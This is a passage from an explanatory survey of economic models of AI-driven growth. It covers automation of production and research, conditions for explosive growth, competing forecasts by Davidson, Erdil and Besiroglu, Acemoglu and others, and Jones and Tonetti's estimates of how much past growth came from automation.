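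The model gives this result only if machines take over new tasks without getting better at old ones. If they also improve at old tasks, as the tractor improved on the plough, either growth or capital's share tends to rise over time. Aghion and colleagues tried to match American history more closely by simulating 30-year bursts of automation separated by 30-year pauses.

In a review of the chapter published in The Unjournal's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Trammell calls this simulation awkward and unnecessary. He points out that capital's share has in fact risen, and that the simple model explains why it could do so without σ being above 1. He also thinks the simple model makes a powerful case for expecting AI to bring "more of the same", since it gives a plausible account of past automation in which machines can come to do nearly everything without any change in growth. This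 is a serious argument, but it depends on the last tasks being as hard to automate as the model assumes. If machines took over all of them within a few decades, the balance would break down.

### What changes when machines do research

Trammell and Korinek divide the effects of AI into two kinds. Capital can replicate itself when machines can do the work of production, because they can then build more machines, and it can improve itself when machines can do research.

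In a model by Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray, which Trammell and Korinek summarise, robots can replace people in making ordinary goods but are less good at making robots. As long as making robots depends on human workers, robots raise the limit on output without removing it. The limit disappears only if one robot, given plenty of equipment, can produce more than one robot's worth of labour. Mookherjee and Ray named this the von Neumann singularity condition, after the mathematician John von Neumann's work on self-replicating machines.

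Aghion and colleagues applied their task model to research to study machines that improve themselves. With σ below 1, automating some research tasks once raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate, because the tasks still done by people soon limit progress again. Continual automation can sustain growth. If machines take over 5% of the remaining research tasks each year and σ is 0.5, a constant number of researchers becomes 10% more effective every year. With returns to research, r, at 0.32, technology would grow by 3.2% a year without any population growth.

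However, the number of machines doing the other research tasks would also have to grow by 10% a year, and an economy growing by 3.2% cannot keep adding them that fast. Aghion and colleagues noted that their result needs enough capital, which the economy would have if β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, were below 1. But β is estimated at about 3.1 for the whole economy.

Trammell and Korinek showed that when β is high, λ = 1 and research machines never improve, technology cannot grow faster than population growth divided by β − 1. For a population growing by 1% a year, the limit is 0.48% a year, against 0.32% with no automation. If the machines also became 20% more effective each year, the limit would rise to 10%, but growth would be about 3.5%, held to that rate by the human researchers. Fast growth therefore requires machines that improve quickly as well as steady automation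 of research. Computers have improved quickly for decades, but much other laboratory equipment has not.

### Two kinds of growth explosion

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of accelerating growth. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, but output remains finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date, as in the explosive equation from the first section.

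Automating all of production leads to a Type I explosion. Output becomes A · K, as in the AK model, except that research keeps raising A. If A starts at 1 and grows by 1% a year, with investment and wear as before, output grows by 16% a year at first and by 36% a year when A has doubled. Trammell pointed out that even a constant number of human researchers would produce a Type I explosion, since A would rise forever, though more and more slowly.

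Automating all of research can lead to Type II even if people still make all the goods. Better technology raises output, which pays for more research machines, and those machines improve technology further. In the simplest case, where production uses only labour, this feedback becomes explosive if r is above 1. If r is 0.32, the feedback fades out because ideas get harder to find faster than the economy can add machines.

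If machines do all the work and all the research, growth always explodes in these models, however quickly ideas get harder to find. Trammell thought this could have been the chapter's headline result, though the chapter does not quite state it. The result assumes that no essential input is in fixed supply. If land or minerals account for a share of output, growth explodes only if r is larger than that share, much as in Kremer's model of population. An r of 0.32 is enough if the share is a tenth, but not if it is a third.

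The chapter also describes an AI system that improves its own intelligence. If each improvement makes the next one sufficiently easier, intelligence explodes, but output doesn't necessarily explode, because production also requires physical work. Output explodes only if the system can keep finding ways to make physical work more productive. Trammell and Korinek treat infinite output as a benchmark that an economy might resemble for a while, until it runs short of a resource such as land or energy.

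### How much automation is enough

Growth can also explode when people still do some of the tasks, if σ is 1 in both production and research. Aghion and colleagues gave the condition, and a simple formula follows from Trammell and Korinek's explanation of it.

Suppose capital's share of output is α and labour's is 1 − α. Machines then take over a fraction f_Y of the work that people do in production and a fraction f_A of the work they do in research. The exponent on capital rises from α to α + f_Y(1 − α) in production, and is f_A in research.

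Now let capital grow by 1% a year while the number of people stays the same. Research effort grows by f_A per cent, and technology eventually grows by r · f_A per cent. Output gains from both the better technology and the extra capital, so it grows by

r · f_A + α + f_Y(1 − α) per cent

The economy builds capital by investing output. If output grows by more than 1%, capital will soon grow by more than 1% as well, which speeds up output again. If output grows by less than 1%, each round is weaker than the one before. Growth therefore explodes when the sum is above 1. Subtracting α from both sides and dividing by 1 − α gives

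f_Y + f_A · r/(1 − α) > 1

With r at 0.32 and labour's share at 0.6, automating all research contributes 0.32/0.6, or 0.53, so machines must also take over about 47% of the human work in production. The last column of the table sets r at 0.43, the value it might reach if machines removed the burden of knowledge.

| Research automated | Production needed, r = 0.32 | Production needed, r = 0.43 |
|---|---|---|
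| 25% | 87% | 82% |
| 50% | 73% | 64% |
| 75% | 60% | 46% |
| 100% | 47% | 28% |

The original proof of this result contained an error, although the condition itself was right. The proof's last step compares two powers of A and, for one set of values that should produce an explosion, requires −0.9 to be greater than 0.2. According to The Unjournal, Trammell found an error in the proof when he reviewed the chapter, and its authors now keep a corrected version online. The appendix to Trammell and Korinek's review gives a full proof, which also shows that growth settles at a constant rate if the sum is exactly 1 and fades if it is lower.

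Crossing the threshold need not have dramatic effects soon. An economy slightly above it would look much like one slightly below it for generations. Suppose that β is 3.1, λ is 1, capital does not wear out, and growth has settled into its accelerating pattern, with capital growing by 5% a year. If machines do all the research and 60% of the human work in production, capital growth takes another 160 years to reach 10% a year. If they do all the work in production as well, it takes 41 years.

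The formula also treats research as a single activity, whereas models from 2026 divide it into several kinds that speed each other up. Its most fragile assumption is that σ is 1. If σ in production is below 1 and people still do even a few essential tasks, automating the rest eventually stops helping, and an explosion requires r to be above 1, however large f_Y is.

### What could hold growth back

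Aghion and colleagues gave most weight to bottlenecks of this kind. They argued that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". The speed of the fastest computer rose by a factor of about 10^11 between 1943 and 2016, yet economic growth did not speed up. Power stations improved far less over the same period, and the laws of thermodynamics limit how much better they can get.

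Even a superintelligent machine could face this problem. Suppose it made 90% of tasks effectively free but could not improve the rest. With σ at 0.5, output would rise tenfold and then stop if the workers and equipment in the other tasks stayed as they were, or a hundredfold and then stop if everyone moved into those tasks. A hundredfold increase would be larger than all the growth in American income per person since 1870, so a bottleneck can prevent explosive growth and still allow a very large one-time rise in output. Economists began to estimate the strength of such bottlenecks only in 2025 and 2026.

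The difficulty of finding ideas is a separate obstacle, and AI would remove only the part caused by the burden of knowledge. Competition could also weaken the incentive to invent. If machines do the first step of each innovation almost instantly and people must do the second, a new product may replace the old one too soon for anyone to profit from the human step.

The models also assume that the economy always invests the same share of its output. Seth Benzell, the other reviewer for The Unjournal, considered this the chapter's main weakness. If young workers do most of the saving, and automation moves income from them to retired owners of capital who spend it, investment falls and later generations can end up poorer. Trammell and Korinek note that people who live off capital currently save more of their income than people who live off wages, so shifting income to owners of capital could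 equally well raise growth.

Economists disagree more deeply about which models deserve attention. Aghion and colleagues concentrated on σ below 1 in research partly because a higher value would let capital alone produce explosive growth, even without AI. Trammell and Korinek objected that economists had neglected explosive growth because they habitually study only models in which growth stays constant. The objection has some merit, but the measured values of σ between capital and labour are well below 1, which is independent evidence for starting with values in that range.

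### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that an explosion in economic growth was already under way, and published his results in 2021. Trammell and Korinek describe two ways he thought such an explosion could happen.

On the supply side, AI might make capital such a good substitute for labour that σ rises above 1. Capital accumulation alone could then sustain growth, and improvements in capital would make growth accelerate. If this had begun, the growth rate and capital's share of income should have been rising.

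On the demand side, consumers might switch to things that computers produce. Suppose the price of these products falls by 35% a year relative to everything else. If the elasticity of substitution σ between the two kinds of product is 1.5, spending on computer products rises by about 17% a year relative to other spending, and the fastest-improving part of the economy gradually comes to make up most of it. If σ is 0.5, relative spending falls by 17% a year, as Baumol's argument predicts. A rising share of income spent on computer-produced goods would therefore have been a warning sign that the fastest-improving part was taking over the economy.

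Nordhaus concluded that, on balance, the evidence up to 2020 supported neither possibility. His supply-side test gives mixed results when applied to the American figures for 2026 in the first section. Productivity growth has not risen, but the official labour share is at a record low. The low labour share is weak evidence for an approaching explosion, because the task model with σ at 0.5 also predicts a long rise in capital's share while growth stays steady.

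## The dispute over explosive growth, 2021 to 2025

Nordhaus's tests could show only whether an explosion in growth had already begun. In 2021, Davidson asked how likely one is before 2100. He took Nordhaus's results as a reason to doubt explosive growth before about 2040, but not in the decades after that.

### How Davidson reached 30%

Davidson called growth explosive if world output rises by more than 30% a year, about ten times the current rate. At 30%, output doubles every 2.6 years. This definition sets a minimum growth rate, whereas in earlier sections "explosive" meant that the growth rate keeps rising.

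He gave a 45% chance to a "virtual worker" by 2080, meaning AI that can do anything a top human worker could do remotely. If such AI arrives, he thought it 80% likely that growth models are right about its tendency to cause explosive growth, and 75% likely that no unforeseen bottleneck prevents it. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 27%. A small chance of explosive growth without such AI brings the total to about 28%, which he rounded to 30%. If the AI does arrive, the chance of explosive growth is 60% (0.8 × 0.75).

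These numbers are rough. Davidson wrote that on another day he might have said 15% or 60%, and that he had done very little research on bottlenecks. He also gave about a 40% chance that growth in income per person would slow to below 1.5% a year, because population growth is falling.

Growth economists thought explosive growth was much less likely. In a 2018 survey by Christensen, experts expected income per person to grow by 2.1% a year on average until 2100, and none gave growth above 6% more than a 10% chance. Davidson took this seriously, but noted that the survey had shown participants only twentieth-century growth data and had not mentioned AI.

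### The price of a digital worker

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, used the same threshold. They concluded that if AI able to do all human tasks arrives this century, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not. (They quote Davidson's 30% as if it also assumed advanced AI, but the comparable figure is his 60%.)

Part of their case needs no new technology. Suppose output depends on workers and capital with exponents of 0.7 and 0.3, and the economy invests a share s of output in capital and in AI workers that cost c dollars each. With American figures for the workforce and the capital stock, and ignoring wear, growth exceeds 30% a year if

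c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

They estimated c from the human brain, which may perform about 3 × 10^22 operations a year. In 2023, a dollar's worth of chips could perform about 2 × 10^18 a year, so the chips needed to match one brain cost about $15,000. At that price, investing 20% of output is enough for explosive growth.

The result is sensitive to the cost because growth in this model is proportional to s/c^0.7. If a brain performs ten times as many operations as assumed, growth at the same investment rate is only 6%. The calculation also leaves out robots and the effect of so much demand on chip prices. On the other hand, the price of computing had been halving every two and a half years.

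Growth could also pass 30% for a while if people kept some of the tasks. If machines make a fraction f of tasks practically free and everyone moves to the rest, the task model from the last section multiplies output by

[1/(1 − f)]^(1/(1 − σ))

The table gives this one-time gain and the longest time it could take with output still growing by 30% a year.

| Tasks left to people | Gain, σ = ⅓ | Longest time | Gain, σ = 0.5 | Longest time |
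|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8-fold | 8 years | 16-fold | 11 years |
| 10% | 32-fold | 13 years | 100-fold | 18 years |
| 5% | 89-fold | 17 years | 400-fold | 23 years |

"Practically free" is a strong assumption. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's chips in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers.

### Testing the objections

**Regulation.** Governments could restrict large training runs or require human judges and doctors. Erdil and Besiroglu thought such rules were unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because the economic and military advantages of AI that replaces workers would be so large. They expected the rules to work like nuclear arms control, which has not stopped nuclear weapons from spreading. They also cited England, which tried to keep its industrial machinery and skilled workers from leaving the country but had given up by the 1840s. But England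 wanted to use the machines itself, so its failure is weak evidence about whether governments can restrict a technology at home, as they have done with nuclear power. Even so, according to the table, rules that reserved a tenth of all tasks for people would prevent explosive growth only if automating the rest took more than 13 to 18 years.

Davidson lists physical experiments as a possible bottleneck, and Erdil and Besiroglu do not discuss them separately. A crop trial takes a growing season, however many AI researchers there are. Such delays would slow new technology, but they would not stop an economy from building more AI workers with the technology it has. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth would be much harder if AI could not speed up research, but they argue that some would still be possible, because giving everyone the living standard of a country's richest residents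 would multiply output many times without any new inventions. Davidson replied more generally that the incentive to remove bottlenecks would be enormous and that AI workers could run much faster than people. Neither he nor Erdil and Besiroglu say in these replies how long the necessary experiments would take, so the objection seems stronger than the attention it received would suggest.

**Land and energy.** According to Erdil and Besiroglu, the Earth receives about a thousand times as much solar energy as people use, and built-up land covers 1.5 million of 100 million habitable square kilometres. If land use rose in proportion to output, output could grow 67-fold before all the habitable land was built up, which would take 16 years at 30% a year. Such limits therefore affect how long explosive growth could last more than whether it could start. The share of output that depends on fixed inputs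 is now well below r, the limit for accelerating growth given in the last section, but it could rise if everything else became abundant.

The speed of construction may matter sooner. China sustained growth of about 10% a year, and even its best years, at about 15%, reached only half the threshold.

**Slow adoption.** Electricity took about thirty years to benefit factories much, according to Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*. Factories had been built around a central shaft that drove every machine, and they gained little until small electric motors let owners rearrange the floor. If AI took 80 years to raise output 10,000-fold, growth would average only 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu considered 30 to 40 years the slowest plausible transition, because automating the hardest tasks probably doesn't take that much more computing than automating the easier ones.

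They also argued that the last tasks matter most. If σ is 0.5 and machines take over 1% of all tasks each year, doing them at almost no cost, growth starts at 2% a year and reaches 4% when half the tasks are left to people and 20% when a tenth are. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, machines take over 1% of the *remaining* tasks each year, and growth stays at 2% forever. The disagreement about adoption is therefore largely about whether each task takes longer to automate than the one before.

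Demand for human services could limit growth from AI, because people may prefer human teachers and therapists, just as they watch human chess players although computers play better. Erdil and Besiroglu guessed that this preference applies to 5% to 10% of tasks. Even if it applied to 25%, automating the rest would raise output eightfold with an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of one third. They considered a σ of 0.7 more realistic, which would make the gain about a hundredfold, but they did not support that value with measurements of what consumers will accept in place of human services. If people could not trust AI to work unsupervised, they would have to keep many decisions for themselves, which would limit growth in a similar way.

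Erdil and Besiroglu discussed nine objections and judged each unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. But if each independently had a 10% chance of preventing it, there would be a 61% chance that at least one did. They replied that the obstacles are not independent, since very capable AI would help overcome most of them and less capable AI would leave many in place. This is reasonable, but it means their even odds of explosive growth depend mainly on how much can be achieved with more intelligence, which they listed as an open question.

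### A gain of 0.7% in ten years

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025), first circulated in 2024, used a version of Hulten's theorem to estimate how much AI would add to productivity over ten years. Under the theorem, if a task accounts for 5% of the economy's costs and becomes 10% cheaper, total costs fall by 0.5%, so TFP rises by about 0.5%.

Acemoglu attributed $19.90 of every $100 of GDP to tasks that AI can affect. He expected AI to be worth using in 23% of these within ten years, which leaves $4.58. Labour accounts for 57% of that, or $2.61, and AI saves 27% of the labour cost, or 70 cents. TFP therefore rises by 0.7% over the decade, or 0.07% a year. In the April 2024 draft, quoted in a blog post also called *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he lowered the ten-year figure to less than 0.55%, because some tasks depend heavily on context and offer no clear measure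 of success for AI to learn from.

Aghion and Bunel put different numbers into the same formula.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks AI can affect | 19.9% | 60% |
| Share of these where using AI pays | 23% | 50% |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 57% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Aghion and Bunel's result is about 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times Acemoglu's. The largest difference is in the first row. Their 60% comes from a study that counted tasks, not the tasks' value, and they assumed the share of GDP would be similar. For the second row, Acemoglu used a study of computer vision at current costs, while Aghion and Bunel let the cost of computing fall by 22% a year. Allowing for falling costs seems right for a ten-year forecast. Combining the lowest and the highest values they considered plausible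 gave a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year.

As a check, they looked at earlier technologies. Annual productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points when electricity spread through European industry in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points during the American computer boom that began in the mid-1990s. They expected the gain from AI to be temporary too, ending once the whole economy has adopted it.

Other ten-year forecasts vary even more. *Miracle or Myth?*, a study published by the OECD, estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth. Haskel and Corrado cite forecasts that it would add 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth.

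### Two different questions

These small numbers do not contradict Davidson's or Erdil and Besiroglu's, because Acemoglu considered only ten years in which AI makes some existing tasks cheaper. Davidson, Erdil and Besiroglu considered the rest of the century and AI that can replace workers altogether. Philippe Aghion has worked on both questions, since he also co-wrote the paper that derived the conditions for a growth explosion.

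Acemoglu's formula could not produce explosive growth, whatever numbers went into it. If AI could do every task, were worth using in all of them and cut labour costs to zero, the formula would give a TFP gain of 57%, or 4.6% a year for ten years. It does not allow the extra output to be invested in more AI workers, and it leaves out research. Aghion and Bunel also excluded research, but noted that AI could permanently raise growth by helping to produce ideas.

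The formula also holds only for small changes, because it keeps each task's share of total costs fixed. That assumption is reasonable for a tool that saves a quarter of the time spent on some office work, and both papers took their cost savings from 2023 studies of such tools. If AI improved enough to do whole jobs within the decade, the formula would be a poor guide even to those ten years.

### Whether human tasks have a limit

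Korinek and Suh's model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) can produce both steady growth and a sharp break. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can perform every task people can. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the amount of computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do all tasks below some level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially as computing improves.

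If there is no upper limit to the complexity of human tasks, some always remain for people. If task complexity follows a particular long-tailed distribution, a constant fraction of the remaining tasks becomes automatable each year, as in the model of Aghion and colleagues, and output and wages grow at about the rate of the past century. If there is an upper limit, machines reach it in a finite time. Korinek and Suh simulated full automation within 20 years and within five, the range the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested in 2023. In these simulations, growth became about ten times faster and wages collapsed.

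Wages can start falling well before full automation. The table shows this for σ = 0.5 and nine units of capital per worker, assuming a unit of capital does as much as one worker in any automated task.

| Tasks automated | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 70% | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| 80% | 9.0 | 3.2 |
| 90% or more | 10.0 | 1.0 |

At first, wages rise because people can concentrate on the remaining tasks. Once 90% of tasks are automated, there are more than enough people for the rest. Some of them then compete with machines, and an extra worker adds no more to output than an extra machine does. More capital postpones this point, which comes at 99% automation if there are 99 units of capital per worker. Wages therefore depend on whether the economy can build machines as fast as it automates tasks.

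A human brain can perform only so many operations, which is a good reason to expect a limit on the complexity of the tasks people do. But Korinek and Suh point out that societies may choose not to automate the work of priests, judges or lawmakers, and that enough such jobs could keep wages growing. It would also be hard to tell from past data whether a limit exists, because an economy with a distant limit looks the same as one without a limit until machines get close to it.

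### Letting investment respond

In Korinek and Suh's main scenarios, AI improves at a given speed regardless of how much the economy invests in it. *GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, makes that speed depend on investment. The economy spends part of its output on chips, data centres, and research into better hardware and software. This spending determines "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for software efficiency. Using more of it for training lets AI do a wider range of tasks, and using more to run trained systems provides more digital workers. Both raise output, which pays for further investment.

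GATE mainly produces a set of simulated paths for growth, investment and automation rather than a single forecast. Users choose how much computing is needed for full automation, how well AI and human work substitute for each other, and how costly it is to build quickly. They can also include limits on land, energy and the heat that computers release. The results therefore depend on disputed assumptions, especially the amount of computing needed for full automation.

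In GATE's standard version, an ideal planner who foresees the future makes all investment decisions. Such a planner would start investing heavily long before AI had proved its value, and would count benefits that real companies cannot turn into profit. Optional settings add uncertainty and make the planner undervalue research. Epoch AI also acknowledged that GATE omits the supply of training data and productivity growth unrelated to AI, and that it assumes a fixed list of tasks, so no new kinds of work appear. The fixed list makes full automation easier to reach, while omitting other productivity growth slows the modelled economy.

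### When computing replaces labour as the scarce input

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asked what people would do in an economy where computers can perform all valuable work. He distinguished bottleneck work, without which growth would stall, from supplementary work, without which it could continue. As computing expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people, because the computers that could do it have more valuable uses. Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo's suggestion that much of today's work "may never be automated" for this reason.

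In the long run, output depends on computing and labour in a simple way:

Y = a(Q + qL)

Here Q is the amount of computing, L the number of workers, q the computing needed to do one worker's job, and a the output from one unit of computing. One more worker adds aq to output, so the wage is aq. A worker earns as much as the computing needed to replace them would earn elsewhere. If software became more efficient at that worker's job alone, q and the wage would both fall.

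Labour's share of income falls to zero, though wages need not. Labour receives 10% of income if the economy has nine times as much computing as it would take to replace all its workers, and 0.1% if it has 999 times as much. Growth then depends on how fast computing expands. If computing grows by 30% a year and a stays constant, output grows by 27% when labour's share is 10%, and by almost 30% when it is 0.1%.

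Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, note that these predictions concern a world with abundant computing. Restrepo's result therefore describes where such an economy would end up, not how soon it would get there. Computing could replace labour as the input that limits growth. Because computing can be accumulated, growth could then be explosive, but only if chips, energy and software expanded fast enough.

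## When the remaining human tasks hold growth back, 2025 to 2026

The work that people still do may limit growth for decades, until computers can do all valuable work. Economists call such limits bottlenecks or weak links. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which a faulty rubber seal destroyed in 1986 even though its other parts worked. In 2025 and 2026, economists began to calculate how much weak links matter, first in research and then in the whole economy.

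### What better machines add to research

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) modelled a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. Three things determine how fast the laboratory makes progress: the fraction of research tasks that machines do, how well they do them for their cost, and the elasticity of substitution σ between tasks, which he assumed is below 1.

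Suppose the laboratory spends a third of its budget on machines, as American and OECD figures roughly suggest, and the machines become 3% more productive. It can now buy the same machine work and save about 1% of its total budget. If it spreads the saving over all its tasks, it makes progress 1% faster. The gain from slightly better machines is therefore their improvement multiplied by their share of research spending, much as in the theorem Acemoglu used for the whole economy.

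This rule overstates the gain from large improvements, because the laboratory spends a smaller share of its budget on machines as they get better. When σ = 0.5, the tasks behave like steps that a project has to go through one after another. Suppose a project takes 12 months, with four months of machine work and eight of human work. Infinitely good machines would do their part instantly and at no cost, leaving eight months, so projects would finish 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory could also spend the freed third of its budget on people. With 1.5 times as many people, the project would take five and a third months, so progress would be 2.25 times as fast overall.

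Other values of σ need a little algebra. In the production function from the first section, output raised to the power −(1−σ)/σ is a sum with one term for each task. If the laboratory divides its budget well, each task's share of that sum equals its share of spending. Infinitely good machines remove their own terms, which leaves a fraction 1 − s, where s is the share of spending on machines. Undoing the power shows that output has grown by a factor of [1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1−σ)). Respending the freed money on the remaining tasks multiplies it by another 1/(1 − s). Progress therefore speeds up by a factor of

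[1/(1 − s)]^(1/(1−σ))

Labour's share of research spending is 1 − s, so a laboratory that spends most of its money on people gains little from better machines alone. It gains even less if AI can replace only some of the machines. If AI replaces half of them, which account for a sixth of all spending, progress speeds up by a factor of only 1.44, even if the AI is infinitely good.

Much larger gains are possible if AI also takes over tasks from people. The table assumes that σ is 0.5 and that machines initially do half of all research tasks, at a third of the total cost. The last column shows how much better machines would have to become, on average, to make progress ten times as fast.

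| Human research tasks that AI takes over | Largest possible speed-up | Improvement needed for a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25-fold | impossible |
| 25% | 4-fold | impossible |
| 50% | 9-fold | impossible |
| 60% | 14-fold | 116-fold |
| 80% | 56-fold | 11-fold |
| 90% | 225-fold | 6.4-fold |
| 100% | no limit | 4.4-fold |

Benjamin Jones chose a tenfold speed-up as his threshold for "transformative" AI because the Industrial Revolution made growth ten to twenty times faster. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". By this calculation, even millions of such geniuses would reach the threshold only if they could do about half of what human researchers do. They would probably reach it first in fields such as pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and much later in drug development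 or particle physics, which depend on experiments.

These immediate gains would fade as ideas got harder to find. Jones points out that if AI raised productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year (the 1.44-fold case), living standards would rise about 50-fold over 150 years. But growth would have to stay at the higher rate throughout. With returns to research, r, at 0.32, a lasting 44% increase in effective research eventually makes technology only 12% better than it would otherwise have been. Even a 225-fold increase makes it only 5.7 times better.

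Weak links can limit growth again when the economy combines the results of different research fields. If AI quickly cured cancer but made no progress on heart disease or dementia, people would live only somewhat longer.

Evidence for σ in research comes mainly from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, who looked at how team members' abilities combine in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They found values below 1 in every field, with a median of about 0.5. These values measure how well a strong researcher makes up for a weak one, which may differ from how well a fast computer makes up for a slow experiment. Jones also points out that a computer can now do in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics, his own field, has not advanced at anything like that pace. His example is good evidence that σ is below 1, but it doesn't help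 us choose between, say, 0.3 and 0.6.

### How much of past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, applied the same idea to the American economy since 1950. (This Jones is Charles.) In their model, either people or machines can do each task, and a firm switches to machines when they become cheaper. On the day of the switch the firm gains nothing, because a machine that has just become worth buying costs as much as the person it replaces. The gain comes afterwards, if machines keep improving faster than people do. If they improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster, then after ten years the machine does the task for 30% less than a person would. This gives

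TFP growth = growth common to all tasks + capital's share × machines' lead

where the lead is the difference between how fast machines and people improve at the tasks they do. Neither term on the right is in official statistics. To work them out, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how quickly machines had taken over tasks, and nobody had recorded that.

They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, to list tasks that were essential in each sector both in 1950 and today. It then estimated what fraction of each task machines did in each decade. By its estimates, the automated share of tasks in the private business sector rose from a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023, which means machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

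Automation multiplies labour, as in the task model of Aghion and colleagues. With σ at 0.3, an automation rate of 1.7% raises the productivity of labour by 1.7/0.7, or 2.4% a year. The measured increase was 2.3%, which leaves −0.1% a year for people getting better at particular tasks and for any other kind of progress. (Official figures for TFP already exclude the gains from better education.) Machines must therefore account for practically all of the 1.2% annual growth in TFP. With capital's share averaging 35%, that requires a lead of about 3.6 points a year.

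These figures are limits rather than exact estimates, because Jones and Tonetti assumed only that firms tend to automate tasks that use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. They think this is likely because many tasks that are hard for people, such as complicated arithmetic, are easy for machines.

Jones and Tonetti calculated that if automation had stopped in 1950, while machines kept getting better at the tasks they already did, at least 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. The machines' tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have dropped to almost zero, and further improvements would have had little effect. They did the same calculation for single industries, with automation stopping in 1987. Motor vehicles would have lost 57% of their TFP growth, retail and software 50% each, and computers 20%.

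The estimated 87% loss of TFP growth depends heavily on σ. At σ = 0.1 the loss is 57%. At σ = 0.5 it is 134%, which means that TFP would have fallen. The automation rate matters even more. If machines took over tasks at half the rate ChatGPT reported, their minimum lead over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and stopping automation might have had almost no effect on growth. Jones and Tonetti call their measurement "heroic". In an earlier draft, from January, they described ChatGPT's estimates as a weak point in the results and put the loss at essentially all TFP growth. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a seminar they gave in February, attributes around half of past growth to automation. The accounting is good evidence that growth depended on machines doing new tasks as well as getting better at old ones, but the percentage is only as reliable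 as ChatGPT's dating of 70 years of automation.

### Free software and free thinking

Jones and Tonetti also asked how much output would rise if machines became infinitely good at tasks that now make up a share s of the economy. Their answer is

[1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1−σ))

This is the first of the two factors in Benjamin Jones's formula. The second is missing because Jones and Tonetti hold fixed the people and equipment in the remaining tasks, whereas a laboratory in Benjamin Jones's formula can use its savings to hire more researchers. The table gives the increase in output for software, which is about 2% of American GDP, and for all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti valued at a third of GDP, or half of what labour earns.

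| Tasks that become free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of output | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Cognitive work, a third of output | 11% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| Cognitive work, half of output | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

Charles Jones published an essay on the subject in the summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. According to *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a Conversable Economist post by the journal's managing editor, GDP rises by 19% in the essay when AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up 50% of the economy's inputs. That corresponds to σ = 0.2 in the last row. The March draft's figure is nearly the same, but it comes from a smaller share and a higher σ, so the agreement is a coincidence.

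A gain of 19% from free and unlimited thinking seems very small. One reason is that the calculation assumes nobody changes jobs. If the people whose work had become free could move to the remaining tasks without loss, the second factor would apply too, and the gain would be 78% with σ at 0.3 and cognitive work at a third of output. An office worker can't become an electrician overnight, but over a decade or two many could retrain, and fewer young people would choose office work. The 19% figure therefore describes the first few years better than the long run.

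### How low σ is

Jones and Tonetti based their σ of 0.3 on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour. Sebastian Gechert and colleagues reviewed many such studies and argued for an average of 0.3. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval found 0.5 to 0.7, and in 2025 Alwyn Young found about 0.4 to 0.5.

These studies do not measure σ between tasks directly. When wages rise, a firm can shift towards the tasks that machines already do, which is the response σ measures, or it can give machines tasks that workers used to do. Estimates of substitution between capital and labour include both responses, so Jones and Tonetti treat them as upper limits on σ. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show how far below the limit σ is, and Young's estimates are compatible with both 0.3 and 0.4.

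Computers provide a separate check, by the same reasoning as Nordhaus's demand-side test. If σ were above 1, their falling price should have raised their share of spending. The share of American business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%. Charles Jones writes in his essay that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive, because people still decide what to calculate. AI can now make some of those decisions itself, so the history of computing may be better evidence about σ than about how many tasks people will keep.

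### Simulating the next sixty years

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti added research to their model. Part of output funds research, which produces new ideas that make machines better at their tasks and people slightly better at theirs. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and funds more research. Goods and ideas come from the same production process, so automating one also automates the other.

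In one version, machines improve as fast as they have in the private business sector, and a 1% increase in ideas makes them 4.13% more productive. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and a 1% increase in ideas makes them 9.96% more productive. In both, a 1% increase in ideas makes people 0.5% more productive, and r is a third.

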